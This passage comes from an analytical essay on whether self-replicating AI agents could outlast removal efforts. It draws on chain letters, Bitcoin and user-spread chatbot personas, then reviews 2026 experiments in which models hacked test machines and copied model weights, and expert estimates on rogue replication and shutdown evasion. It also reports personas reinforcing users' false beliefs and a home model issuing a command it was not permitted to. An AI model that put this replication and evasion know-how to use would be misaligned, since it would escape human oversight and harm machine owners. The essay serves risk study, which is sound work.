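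In Tierra, a program broken by a copying error stayed broken unless another error happened to fix it. Chain letters had no intelligence of their own, but the people copying them could read the text and fix or improve it. VanArsdale identified twelve types of letter that dominated in turn, and found that some of the changes that helped one version displace another were deliberate improvements.

A chain letter that asks for 20 copies needs only one recipient in 20 to obey to maintain its numbers. If 6% obey, each letter has an average of 1.2 successors. A line of worms with the same average dies out 69% of the time if successors arrive independently. But because each recipient of the letter sends either 20 copies or none, a line that starts with one letter dies out about 98% of the time. The author would have to send around 230 letters for a 99% chance that at least one line survives. Bennett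 and colleagues consider it certain that many letters went extinct because too many recipients broke the chain, and most of those texts are probably lost.

Chain letters are good evidence that a very simple replicator can last for decades. They are weak evidence that it can survive attempts to remove it, because nobody seems to have made a sustained effort to eliminate luck letters.

### Bitcoin pays its hosts

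Bitcoin, a digital currency launched in 2009, pays people to help keep it running. Thousands of computers keep copies of the record of who owns which coins. Some of the computers' owners, called miners, compete to add the next batch of transactions to the record, and the winner receives new coins and fees.

In *DAOs, Democracy and Governance* (2016), the cryptographer Ralph Merkle called Bitcoin "the first example of a new form of life". Anyone can run a copy of the software, the copies check each other, and the system discards corrupted ones. Most importantly, Bitcoin pays people to keep it running. Shutting it down directly would mean shutting down every server that hosts it, in many countries, even though many people want to use it. Merkle thought the only realistic way to end it was to make it "starve to death" by making it so useless that nobody would pay for it.

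The payments also help replace lost miners. The system issues new coins at a roughly fixed rate, however many miners there are. If half the mining capacity disappears, each remaining miner earns twice as many coins once the system has adjusted, which gives others a reason to join, provided the coins keep their value. In 2021 China banned mining, and the network lost about half its computing power. It recovered within months as miners moved their machines abroad and others expanded. The ban was a serious removal effort, though it applied only on Chinese territory.

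But the willing owners that a population depends on also govern it. Merkle's claim that Bitcoin can't be changed is too strong. In August 2010 somebody exploited a bug to create about 184 billion coins, although the rules allow only 21 million. Developers published a corrected version within hours, and enough miners adopted it to replace the faulty part of the record. *Bitcoin, a DAO?* (2026) analyses Bitcoin as an organisation that governs itself and adapts without a legal entity behind it.

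I think this reply is right about Bitcoin's users as a group, but not about any one of them. A computer's owner can switch it off but has no power over the other computers. So Bitcoin is probably uncontrollable in the sense that no single action would stop it, even though its users could change or abandon it together. Their ability to do so is little help to a government that wants Bitcoin gone.

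Bitcoin is poor evidence that a lasting population needs little intelligence, because skilled programmers maintain it. It is relevant here mainly because it shows that software can get onto other people's computers without a break-in if they are paid to run it.

### Chatbot personas that users pass on

A chatbot's persona is the character it plays, which depends on the model's training and the text it is given. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes personas that users helped spread. Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. In a typical case, a user came to believe that GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, had "awakened", and began posting its writings, often about spirals.

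Some users shared short texts, called seeds, meant to bring out a similar character in other people's chats. Others kept "spores", records from which they could restore a particular character. When Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer GPT-5, about half produced the intended sort of character. People still did the copying, as with a chain letter, but unlike a photocopied letter, the model could adapt what it wrote to each user.

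Lopez considered most cases parasitic because the chatbot reinforced the user's false beliefs, though some seemed harmless or even helpful. One commenter objected that people who think they are helping a sentient being are acting out of misguided altruism, and that a parasite's host doesn't usually volunteer. Lopez answered that something can be a parasite whether or not its host consents. Lopez and the commenter both explained the copying by what users believed and felt, which matters more to how such text spreads than whether it is called parasitic.

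The 2026 essay *Persona Parasitology* argues that the replicator is the pattern of text, and that the persona is something like a symptom. A friendly persona could therefore be part of a pattern that harms its users as it spreads. The essay predicted that distinct variants would develop for different ways of spreading, and said that the theory would be weakened if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026. Nobody seems to have published the counts needed to check this.

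Even for 2025, the evidence is too thin to estimate how many new users each existing user brought in, or to tell whether the personas were ever above the spread threshold. Lopez reported a sharp rise around the start of April and a noticeable cooling in August, but gave no totals. The accounts belonged to people who publicised their chatbots, so the evidence leaves out users who kept theirs private and people who tried a seed once and lost interest.

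### What happened when OpenAI withdrew the model

The August cooling coincided with OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. Users protested, and the company restored the model within days. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts that used the campaign's hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship with it. In a smaller sample, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of such attachment in 402 of 1,482 posts.

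These are among the few real counts of people who wanted to keep an AI system going, but they don't measure how many people spread spiral personas. Many campaigners just preferred GPT-4o's style or had built their work around it.

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, 2026). It did so on 13 February, and this time the protests didn't bring the model back. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that developers would still be able to use the model through its programming interface. Some users tried to recreate their AI partners on Anthropic's Claude, according to PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a new home*. But this left them dependent on Anthropic's retirement schedule instead of OpenAI's, and running a model at home still took a lot of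 computing power.

*Persona self replication experiment*, a forum post from April 2026, credits OpenAI with ending the wave of personas. The company trained its models not to support them, redirected suspicious conversations to a different model, and finally switched off GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The post argues that this worked only because OpenAI controlled the weights and hardware, OpenAI was willing to act, and no competitor offered the personas a refuge.

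The same post reports a laboratory test of whether a persona could move to other models if it had more help. The researchers took a persona from Reddit and gave it a more capable model as an assistant and a way to train other models. The original then had to tell its own answers from those of its copy. It did about as well as guessing, choosing correctly in 29 of 50 cases with a copy on GPT-4o and in 26 of 50 with one on Llama, a model from another company.

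This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the copies were still receiving the persona's written instructions. Without those instructions, the original recognised the GPT-4o copy as different in 49 of 50 cases. An untrained GPT-4o given the instructions passed for the original in 39 of 50, so the test doesn't show that training made the copies faithful. A separate measure suggests training changed GPT-4o's stated preferences considerably, but Llama's only slightly. The researchers also provided everything the persona needed, and nobody was trying to stop it.

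### Agents that leave the model behind

Spiral personas need people to pass them on, but *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 essay by the forum writer eggsyntax, describes a kind of replicator that might not. Its example is OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to tools so that it can act as an agent. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, hold the instructions and memory that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. An agent could copy these files to another server and start a second agent there. The model would stay on a company's computers, and both agents would use it over the internet.

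Eggsyntax expects these files to become a problem before copied weights do. Even with an agent's accumulated notes, they are probably no more than a millionth the size of a large model's weights, and copying them takes much less skill. Small changes to the files could also make some agents better at spreading than others, so selection could start early. Eggsyntax thinks the harm would probably be smaller, closer to what computer viruses do than to what a capable model running out of control could do.

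An agent that doesn't carry its own model depends on other companies to host it, supply the model and accept payment, and any of them can refuse. A model provider that recognises the agents could disable all of those using its models at once, much as registering one domain halted WannaCry. Eggsyntax agreed that providers had a great deal of power while only a few offered good enough models, but doubted that they could easily find the agents among the enormous volume of ordinary requests.

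A commenter who was running an OpenClaw agent raised two further obstacles. The best models were expensive and passive, constantly asking for permission and showing no tendency to spread. The commenter expected this to change once open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, became as capable as the leading models of March 2026, perhaps within six to nine months (about September to December 2026). Late that year, the best open-weight models were only some months behind the leading ones.

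The cut-off argument is therefore probably weaker than it was in March. If many companies host the same open-weight model, no single provider can withdraw it. However, an agent that has to run the model itself loses the advantage of its small files, because it also needs the weights and powerful hardware.

All of this is a forecast, and the essay documents no population of agents that lasted without human help. eggsyntax put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20%. It was also hard to know what OpenClaw agents were doing on their own. Many of their most striking posts appeared on Moltbook, a social network for agents, where observers often couldn't tell whether a human had written or prompted them.

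### Cooperation in place of technical skill

A replicator with willing hosts doesn't need a way into other people's machines, which is often the hardest part of a worm to build. The hosts can also repair damaged copies and move them to new equipment, as typists did for chain letters, so the replicator itself may need no technical ability. The process as a whole still needs intelligence, which the hosts provide.

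Defenders have no software flaw to repair, and a host who wants to keep a copy won't welcome help removing it. Defenders may have to make the program or text less attractive, as Merkle suggested for Bitcoin, or withdraw something that hosts can't supply themselves. Anyone with a photocopier could keep a chain letter going, but the thousands of people who campaigned for GPT-4o didn't have its weights, so they could use it only where OpenAI still offered it.

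## Experiments in which language models copied themselves to other machines

Unlike GPT-4o, an open-weight model can run on any sufficiently powerful computer, including one that a program has broken into. A program that carries such a model with it needs no account with a model provider. It might also break into kinds of machines that its makers never considered, which Slammer could not do. But every copy needs a very large model file and hardware that can run it.

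Three groups of researchers published tests of such programs in 2026, all on machines they had set up for the purpose.

### Breaking in was easier than moving the model

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 1,000 runs at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous capabilities of AI systems. In each run, an agent on one machine was told to break into a second machine and install a working model there. The agent had to find the second machine's weakness, get in, transfer the weights and the software that lets the model act as an agent, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered a request. Earlier replication tests had given the model access to the second machine, so it did not have to break in.

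| Model | Weights it installed | Successes, leaving out refusals | Successes among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Larger Qwen model | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Larger Qwen model | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Larger Qwen model | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Larger Qwen model | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 |
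| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 |
| Qwen3.5-122B (the larger Qwen model) | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 |

The 81% is how often Opus 4.6 succeeded in installing an open-weight model from the Qwen family, not how often it copied itself. The researchers used a Qwen model because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights. A population that Opus started this way would consist of Qwen models, which succeeded far less often. Qwen3.6-27B is the better example of self-copying, since it copied its own weights in a third of the runs it didn't refuse.

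Leaving out refusals makes sense when measuring ability, but a replicator that refuses half the time spreads half as fast, and the larger Qwen model refused 62% of the time in the basic test. Refusals are probably a weak limit on spread, though, because Air and colleagues found them inconsistent and anyone who has an open-weight model can retrain it not to refuse.

In most of the Claude models' failed runs, the agent had already broken into the second machine. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 took full control of it in every run they didn't refuse, but usually failed to get a working model onto it. Opus 4 transferred the weights in only 8 of 36 runs, compared with 35 of 36 for Opus 4.6, so nearly all the improvement between those two models was in the steps after the break-in.

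A worm needs almost no skill to copy itself, so breaking in is the harder step. In these experiments copying was harder, partly because the targets were easy to break into, but also because installing a large model on an unfamiliar machine is harder than sending a few hundred bytes. Carrying a model therefore gives a replicator more intelligence but also raises the amount it needs just to copy itself.

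### Chains of copies

Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make further copies. They saved the state of a machine on which the larger Qwen model had installed itself, and used that copy as the attacker in the next round. Again excluding refusals, the success rate fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If each copy tried only once, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three steps.

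These low rates are less reassuring than they look, however, because a copy that fails can try again. A successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. Suppose a copy makes one attempt every hour and 6% of its attempts succeed. It produces 1.4 new copies a day, and the population grows if copies last longer than about 17 hours on average. With refusals included, the third step succeeded in 6 of 421 runs, and at that rate copies would have to last about three days on average for the population to grow.

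The calculation assumes that each copy gets a fresh, unprotected machine with suitable hardware every hour. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory, but they did not test whether their agents could do it. They always gave the agents the name of the next target. Each target had one easily exploited weakness and none of the firewalls, limits on repeated attempts or intrusion alarms that a company would normally use. Getting from the website to control of the whole machine was also easier than it usually is on a real server.

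In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread through four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave the agent on the first machine one instruction and did not intervene again until they ended the experiment. Each copy broke into the next machine, which had a different weakness from the last, and passed on the weights and the original instruction. Making the three new copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last one was working when the researchers stopped the experiment. One successful chain shows that this can happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often it would.

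### A week on a test network of 33 machines

In June 2026, researchers from the University of Toronto and three other institutions published *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, which describes a worm that had to find its own targets within an isolated network. The network had 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and household-type devices. The researchers had given them weaknesses common in real companies. The worm ran 15 times, for seven days each, without human help.

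On average, the worm gained a high level of control over 23.1 of the network's 33 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The paper gives the first figure as 73.8% of the network, but it is 70%. The 73.8% is apparently the share of the 31.3 weaknesses that the worm had identified. The longest line of descent was seven generations, and the average across runs was about five. This is better evidence of sustained spread than Palisade's chains, because the copies chose their own route through a mixed network.

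The worm spread much more slowly than older worms such as Slammer, making about 20 copies in a week. But Slammer exploited a single weakness, while this worm devised a separate attack for each machine. It also read published warnings to learn how to exploit three weaknesses that became public only after the model's training had ended. Conficker would have needed a similar ability to infect newer versions of Windows after its operator left.

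The worm used an open-weight model small enough to run on one GPU, the kind of processor that runs large AI models. Copies on machines with a suitable GPU ran the model there, and copies on weaker machines sent their queries to the machines running it. The worm could therefore reach devices that couldn't run the model, but the copies on those devices lasted only as long as their connection to a stronger machine.

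The researchers deliberately added nothing to hide the worm's activity or reduce its traffic, and they built in features to contain it. In the paper, they withheld important parts of the design and details of the software around the model. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns* notes that they didn't name the model either. The university is setting up a process to give vetted researchers access.

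This caution is sensible, but it makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much intelligence the model itself contributed. According to the researchers, small models had done badly in earlier tests mainly because they lacked specialised knowledge, and software written around the model can make up for much of that. Some of the worm's competence came from the people who built it, as it did with Conficker. The result is good evidence of what a small model can do with a carefully designed program, but much weaker evidence of what it could do alone.

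Another paper, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes the experiment as stronger evidence for adaptation than for covert operation. That seems right, since the network was deliberately vulnerable and the worm did nothing to hide itself.

### Fifteen TV boxes and eight simulated devices

If a model could run on cheap household devices, a replicator would have many more machines to choose from. Zhou and Freeman (2026) examine this possibility for the AI company Anthropic. Their article, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describes two main experiments.

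In the first experiment, the researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and connected them. No single box had enough memory for the model, a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters (individual weights), so each box ran part of it. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a short piece of text, usually a little less than a word). At that speed, a 1,000-token reply takes about 43 minutes.

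The second experiment tested spreading, and used cloud computers instead of TV boxes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes a network of eight that imitated Android devices. A program on one of them had to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. With only five trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 95%.

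GLM-5.2 is much larger than the models in the article's argument about household devices. Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in sequence. One with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Small models also did better when earlier copies left notes for later ones. Nolan reports that success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later generations, although the models had not changed.

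From the past rate of improvement, Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 in these tests by the end of 2026. They think small replicators carrying their own weights may be possible soon afterwards, but this second prediction is much less certain. The tests were easier than real conditions, and Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. The researchers therefore treat the results as an upper bound. They write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, 2026).

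### What carrying a model costs

| Program | Size | Hardware that ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 376 bytes | Any server with the vulnerable database program |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 768 megabytes | One small computer with 4 gigabytes of memory |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | Too large for one TV box | 15 TV boxes, about $825 in total |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | Less than 119 gigabytes | One data-centre GPU, $1–2 an hour to rent |
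| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | About 119 gigabytes | Two newer data-centre GPUs, $5–8 an hour to rent |

The larger Qwen model is about 300 million times the size of Slammer. Transferring its weights over a connection of 100 megabits a second takes more than two and a half hours, while transferring Slammer takes about 30 millionths of a second. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent chose to download the weights from a public website instead. The machine it was copying from then didn't have to send them, but the copy depended on that website.

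A replicator that rented its own hardware would need roughly $700 to $1,500 a month for each copy of the smaller Qwen model. The Toronto researchers emphasise that one that breaks into machines doesn't pay for them. But Air and colleagues acknowledge that only a small fraction of the servers on the internet have suitable GPUs.

The data-centre GPUs in those servers are also expensive, so whoever pays for them will probably notice if something else is using them. Companies do sometimes lose track of rented servers, but somebody still gets the bill. Conficker and Mirai lasted on machines that nobody looked after, but most such machines are too weak for a replicator that carries a capable model.

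The TV boxes were an attempt to get around this, at a large loss of speed. Saxton, who writes a personal blog, tried the opposite compromise in October 2026 by putting a much smaller model on the cheap computer that controls his lights. It wrote about 13 tokens a second, more than 30 times as fast as the 15 boxes. It followed simple rules and interpreted "about a third" as a brightness of 33. But it also issued a command for a garage light, which was not one of the three devices its instructions permitted.

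Saxton concludes from one evening's test with six prompts that computing power is no longer the hard part. That may be true for switching on lights, but the model in the test did not try to copy itself. Hardware remains part of the difficulty for a replicator, because the models that fit comfortably on neglected devices still make mistakes over a long series of steps.

### Objections about size, traffic and detection

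Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, says in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that replicating a full language model "is not like copying a small worm across a network." He thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos would currently need too much hardware to replicate itself.

He is almost certainly right about the largest models. Nolan reports that some are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters. If such a model needed as much space per parameter as the larger Qwen model, it would take up about 5,000 gigabytes and require more than 60 GPUs of the kind that Palisade used in pairs.

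But Palisade's chain across three continents used a model with 27 billion parameters, which did as well as GPT-5.4 in the basic test. Small models are also improving without getting bigger. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters never completed the process, but its successor of the same size did in 13% of runs. The objection about size therefore applies to some replicators, but not to the ones the researchers tested.

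Experts also told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably attract attention. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly made a similar point about Palisade's study. In Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he describes test environments as "like soft jelly" and says monitoring would change the outcome.

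Air and colleagues accept that detection is possible in principle, but argue that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models and that the copies in their experiments were not all set up in the same way. They also point out that a copy takes under an hour to make, while companies took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant. The comparison is not quite fair, because that median covers intruders who tried to stay hidden. An intruder that fills a disk and occupies an expensive processor may be detected sooner.

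However, detection matters less for long-term survival than this exchange implies. Defenders could see Conficker's infected machines for years, and the worm survived anyway. Heavy traffic puts a replicator at risk if somebody is willing to act on it. A company would probably act if its GPUs were involved, but the owner of a TV box might not act even if an internet provider sent a warning, judging by the emailed warnings that had no effect on Mirai.

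Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, criticized Anthropic's experiments more sharply. He objected that the researchers' own software had started the programs, that the programs were instructed to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Kurtzer, quoted by Nolan, said the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still didn't demonstrate what the headline suggested.

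The missing login is the most serious of these points, because real worms need most of their skill to get in. The eight-device result therefore provides little evidence of how fast such a program would spread on real devices. The instruction to spread matters less here, because every worm's author builds in that aim, and a population is no easier to remove because a human chose its goal. The instruction would matter a great deal in judging whether an AI model might start replicating unprompted, which these experiments did not measure.

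Antoine Casanova-Mazet, of HIM Business School, called Palisade's program "a worm with a planner attached". But he thought the speed of improvement was new, as Anthropic's models had gone from 6% to 81% on the same task within a year. Watkins considers criminals who use AI agents to speed up ordinary attacks a more realistic worry for now than models spreading across the internet. The experiments don't contradict this view.

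### Nobody tried to remove the copies

None of the three studies tested whether the copies could survive people trying to delete them. Palisade stopped after three steps, the Toronto group measured how far its worm got in a week, and Anthropic counted how many of eight devices the program reached. The experiments therefore provide some evidence about the spread rate in the epidemic models under favourable conditions, but none about the removal rate.

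The researchers base their warnings about removal on a different argument. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off. Air and colleagues make a similar argument, and Jeffrey Ladish, one of the Palisade researchers, believes that soon nobody would be able to shut down a rogue AI.

History only partly supports this argument. Neither Slammer nor the Morris worm could be shut down from a central point, but Slammer lasted for years, while administrators removed the Morris worm within days. The lack of an off switch rules out one quick way to remove such software, and whether it is removed some other way depends on who owns the machines.

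Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double only every few days, which would give defenders more time than they had with Slammer. A population that doubles every three days when nobody removes copies has a spread rate of about 0.23 a day, so it persists if copies last longer than 4.3 days on average. Mirai infections that disappeared without notice from the provider seem to have lasted 10 to 16 days, so ordinary restarts would not end such a population. A provider that disconnected infected customers within two or three days would end it on its own network.

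A model spread over many boxes would be more fragile. If each of 15 boxes restarts every 10 to 16 days on average, one drops out about once a day. The model then stops unless the program can replace the missing part, and working out how to do that might take a while at 0.39 tokens a second.

The ability to adapt could matter most, but the evidence on it is the least complete. Unlike Slammer and Conficker, the Toronto worm could look for another way in after someone fixed a weakness, and its use of newly published weaknesses suggests it would sometimes find one. But the published results don't show how much of the network it would have reached if someone had been repairing machines while it spread.

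Defenders can use the same technology. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who was not directly involved in the study, told Scientific American that AI can help to fix hidden weaknesses as well as find them. The researchers suggest adapting their worm to do this. It would help most on machines whose owners install fixes, which many owners of Conficker-infected computers never did.

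## Expert estimates of the minimum capability

Estimates of how capable an AI program would need to be to outlast attempts to remove it range from the skill of an ordinary programmer to superhuman intelligence. These are informed guesses, and much of the range comes from people answering different questions. Keeping a few copies running takes much less ability than infecting millions of machines or competing with AI companies.

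### Infecting millions of machines

The most systematic estimate is about starting a large outbreak. Halstead and Righetti, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argue that most people can't release a worm that damages data on the scale of WannaCry because very few can develop what they call an elite exploit. Such an exploit works on more than 10 million machines, needs no action by the user, and lets the attacker run any code with at least administrator privileges. They think developing one is harder than all the other work on such a worm combined.

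They tested this view in a survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight security experts and 13 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) answered in July and August 2025. Four experts and 13 superforecasters answered a second round in December and January. Respondents considered a scenario in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, develop an elite exploit in three months.

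In the first round, the median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41% in this scenario, 3.5 times as high as without further progress in AI. The median superforecaster said 15%, a threefold increase. These answers support the idea that exploits are a major bottleneck. But both figures are below 50%, so respondents presumably saw other obstacles too, such as whether anyone able to release such a worm would want to. The sample was small, and Halstead and Righetti chose experts who were easy to recruit.

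The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, according to the report's summary. A later chapter gives 2032 and 2030 for the first round, so the summary's dates probably come from the second. Halstead and Righetti write that these forecasts "now appear conservative", because Anthropic's Claude Mythos model appeared after the survey. Mythos produced 181 working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced only two in several hundred attempts.

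Halstead and Righetti found it hard to rule out that an unrestricted open-weight model as capable as Mythos would be enough for their scenario. They did not conclude that the scenario had come true, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public and none of the exploits Anthropic had described met all their criteria for an elite exploit.

In *AI Replication* (2024), the security researcher Chris Rohlf had also treated breaking into systems as a major obstacle. He pointed out that an agent usually can't inspect a remote system for flaws. Human attackers have the same problem, and often find it easier to trick somebody into letting them in. He attributed the decline of internet-wide worms partly to faster patching, better detection and a more varied internet. Unknown flaws had also become so valuable for spying and crime that attackers were less willing to use them on a worm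 that would be easily detected. He concluded that autonomous replication by AI was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term.

Part of this argument is out of date. Rohlf wrote in October 2024 that no existing model could discover and reliably exploit software flaws, but Mythos can. His point about distant systems has held up better, because the laboratory agents of 2026 attacked machines that researchers had deliberately left vulnerable.

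However, the difficulty of finding a powerful exploit is weak evidence of how long a population can last. Halstead and Righetti studied worms that people release to wipe, encrypt or corrupt data, which gives owners a strong reason to act. They excluded botnets and worms that change their own code after release. By their definition, Conficker's exploit probably counts as elite. Slammer's does not, because too few machines ran the software it attacked, but Slammer still lasted for years.

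A worm may not need an elite exploit even to cause damage. Expert reviewers told Halstead and Righetti that several other kinds of worm might do comparable harm, including ones that adapt their code to evade defences. The program in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* is close to that kind. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that such worms may become possible at a lower level of AI capability than the one they examined.

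### Earning enough to keep running

A program could rent computers instead of breaking into them, but it would then need an income. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a forum post (Segerie, May 2024), centers on this possibility. "Autonomous replication and adaptation" means that an AI system obtains resources, copies itself and deals with new obstacles without human help. Segerie argued that if a suitable processor costs $1 an hour, an agent able to earn that much continuously could start something like exponential growth, though the number of copies would probably level off.

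Rohlf was sceptical overall, but he thought an agent could probably earn more than it costs to run, though not enough to train new models. Online work pays too little for most people to live on, but an agent can do it around the clock and accept pennies per task. For survival, this income matters more than his doubts, because a population can persist without ever training a better model.

An agent that only breaks even, earning exactly the $1 an hour its processor costs, can never afford a second copy. If it earns $1.10 an hour, it saves $2.40 a day and needs ten days to save the $24 that a second processor costs for its first day. If each new copy can then support itself, the spread rate is 0.1 a day, and the population grows only if copies last longer than ten days on average. An agent that earns $2 an hour can afford a new copy every day, so its population can survive much faster removal.

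Competition could make it hard for self-sustaining agents to break even. One commenter on Segerie's post argued that companies would run money-making agents too, and would keep adding them as long as this was profitable. Prices for the work would fall, or the cost of computing would rise, until little profit was left. An agent that has to hide would probably have higher costs than its legal competitors. This argument applies less to agents that rely on stolen computing power or money.

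The more recent *Personality Self-Replicators* also treats getting money as harder than copying. In March 2026, eggsyntax judged that existing models could already do the copying easily. People were also experimenting with agents meant to cover their own costs. Many of these attempts failed and some succeeded, though eggsyntax found it hard to tell real successes from hype.

eggsyntax estimated that agents that carry their own weights would need to be much more capable, to the point where an AI takeover would be a real risk. Palisade's tests are evidence against this, because a fairly small open-weight model that was nowhere near able to seize power copied its own weights to easy targets.

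### Surviving attempts to shut it down

The best-known estimate of the skill required comes from the comments on Segerie's 2024 post. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, said that most humans could do tasks such as buying computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, of the research organisation Redwood Research, thought this underestimated the skill needed, and guessed that autonomous replication and adaptation would take "a decent but not amazing software engineer". Ngo replied that Greenblatt was probably right.

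Neither explained how he arrived at his level, so their agreement is only weak evidence. It is also unclear how much opposition Greenblatt had in mind. A decent engineer can rent a server and install a model on it, but being able to do that doesn't show that the engineer could keep a network running for years while investigators look for it.

Greenblatt and Ngo disagreed more about what would happen after the first copies were running. Greenblatt thought such agents would have vast amounts of fairly skilled labour, an advantage no human organisation had ever had. Ngo answered that the more labour they had, the easier they would be to detect and shut down. He thought it might be difficult to stop agents from committing crimes, but relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing power. Greenblatt doubted that such payments would be easy to stop, because so many people buy and rent the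 necessary hardware.

Ngo's reply is a better argument that such a population would stay small than that it would disappear. Defenders may lose interest once the agents are rare, so eliminating them by cutting off computing power would require a method that works against a few inconspicuous copies as well as a large, obvious operation.

Hjalmar Wijk, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, took a position between the two in the same discussion. He thought it might be "quite tough" to shut down every rogue AI operation, but certainly possible to limit their scale. In his view, surviving would be challenging in many ways but would not require superhuman ability. He said he was not claiming that the agents could obtain 5% of the world's AI processors, or that these skills alone would make a takeover possible.

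Wijk compared the agents to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which have often survived expensive efforts to eliminate them. Botnets have a more mixed record. Arresting its operator may have ended Kelihos, but that method would not work on a population without an operator. Rohlf made a related point about deterrence, writing that "There is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers."

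Segerie went further than Wijk and argued that a fully adaptive agent would be impossible to eradicate, because it would need to persist in only one place to spread again. This overstates what one copy can do, since the descendants of a single survivor often die out by chance. But he also expected that people could download the model and start it again. They could then restart the population as often as they wanted, though it would depend partly on their help. He thought early, less adaptive versions would probably be "very dumb" and that society could stop them if they caused too much disruption.

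### Keeping up with AI companies and causing a disaster

Ngo's main objection was that surviving on the margins would not make rogue agents very dangerous. To stay relevant, he argued, they would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies, even though they would have far less computing power and people would be hunting them. He thought superintelligent systems could do this, but models around or slightly above human level could not. He worried more about the millions of models that people would deliberately put to work, some of them on very sensitive tasks.

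Segerie estimated a 60% chance that fully adaptive agents would lead to an irreversible process and a gradual loss of human control. He did not expect the first agents that could replicate to cause this, but thought selection would favour copies that were better at preserving themselves. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, METR's 2024 "rogue replication" threat model covers agents that acquire resources, evade shutdown and could grow to the equivalent of millions of people.

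Greenblatt agreed with Ngo that less computing power would be a serious handicap. But he worried that governments might one day want to slow AI development, and that agents outside anyone's control would keep going. He suggested that powerful uncontrolled AIs might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work. Even a population too small to overtake anyone could therefore undermine a slowdown.

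The argument resumed in 2026, after the Toronto worm. The forum writer Derelict argued that such worms are specialists, so they don't have to match the leading models at everything, and that they use stolen computing power while defenders have to pay for theirs. A reply argued that leading models would find and repair so many weaknesses that worms running on weaker models would be left with "only scraps no one cared about". It also forecast that rogue agents would never control more than 1% of the computing power used to run AI models.

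That forecast is compatible with a population that lasts, since Conficker and Mirai survived on machines that nobody cares about. A commenter who works in computer security also doubted that most companies would use AI to secure their systems. The commenter estimated that at least two in three companies could not withstand a targeted attack by a moderately skilled attacker for more than a few weeks, but admitted that clients often call because somebody has already hacked them.

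### Sorting the estimates by question

| Question | What it would take | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Copying an agent's files and starting a second agent | Models available in early 2026 | *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026) |
| Paying for its own operation | Ordinary online work | Rohlf (2024) |
| Replicating and dealing with obstacles | The skill of a decent software engineer | Greenblatt (2024) |
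| Surviving a concerted effort at removal, on a small scale | Roughly human-level ability | Wijk (2024) |
| Releasing a worm that does billions of dollars of damage | Usually an elite exploit | Halstead and Righetti (2026) |
| Keeping up with leading AI companies | Superintelligence | Ngo (2024) |

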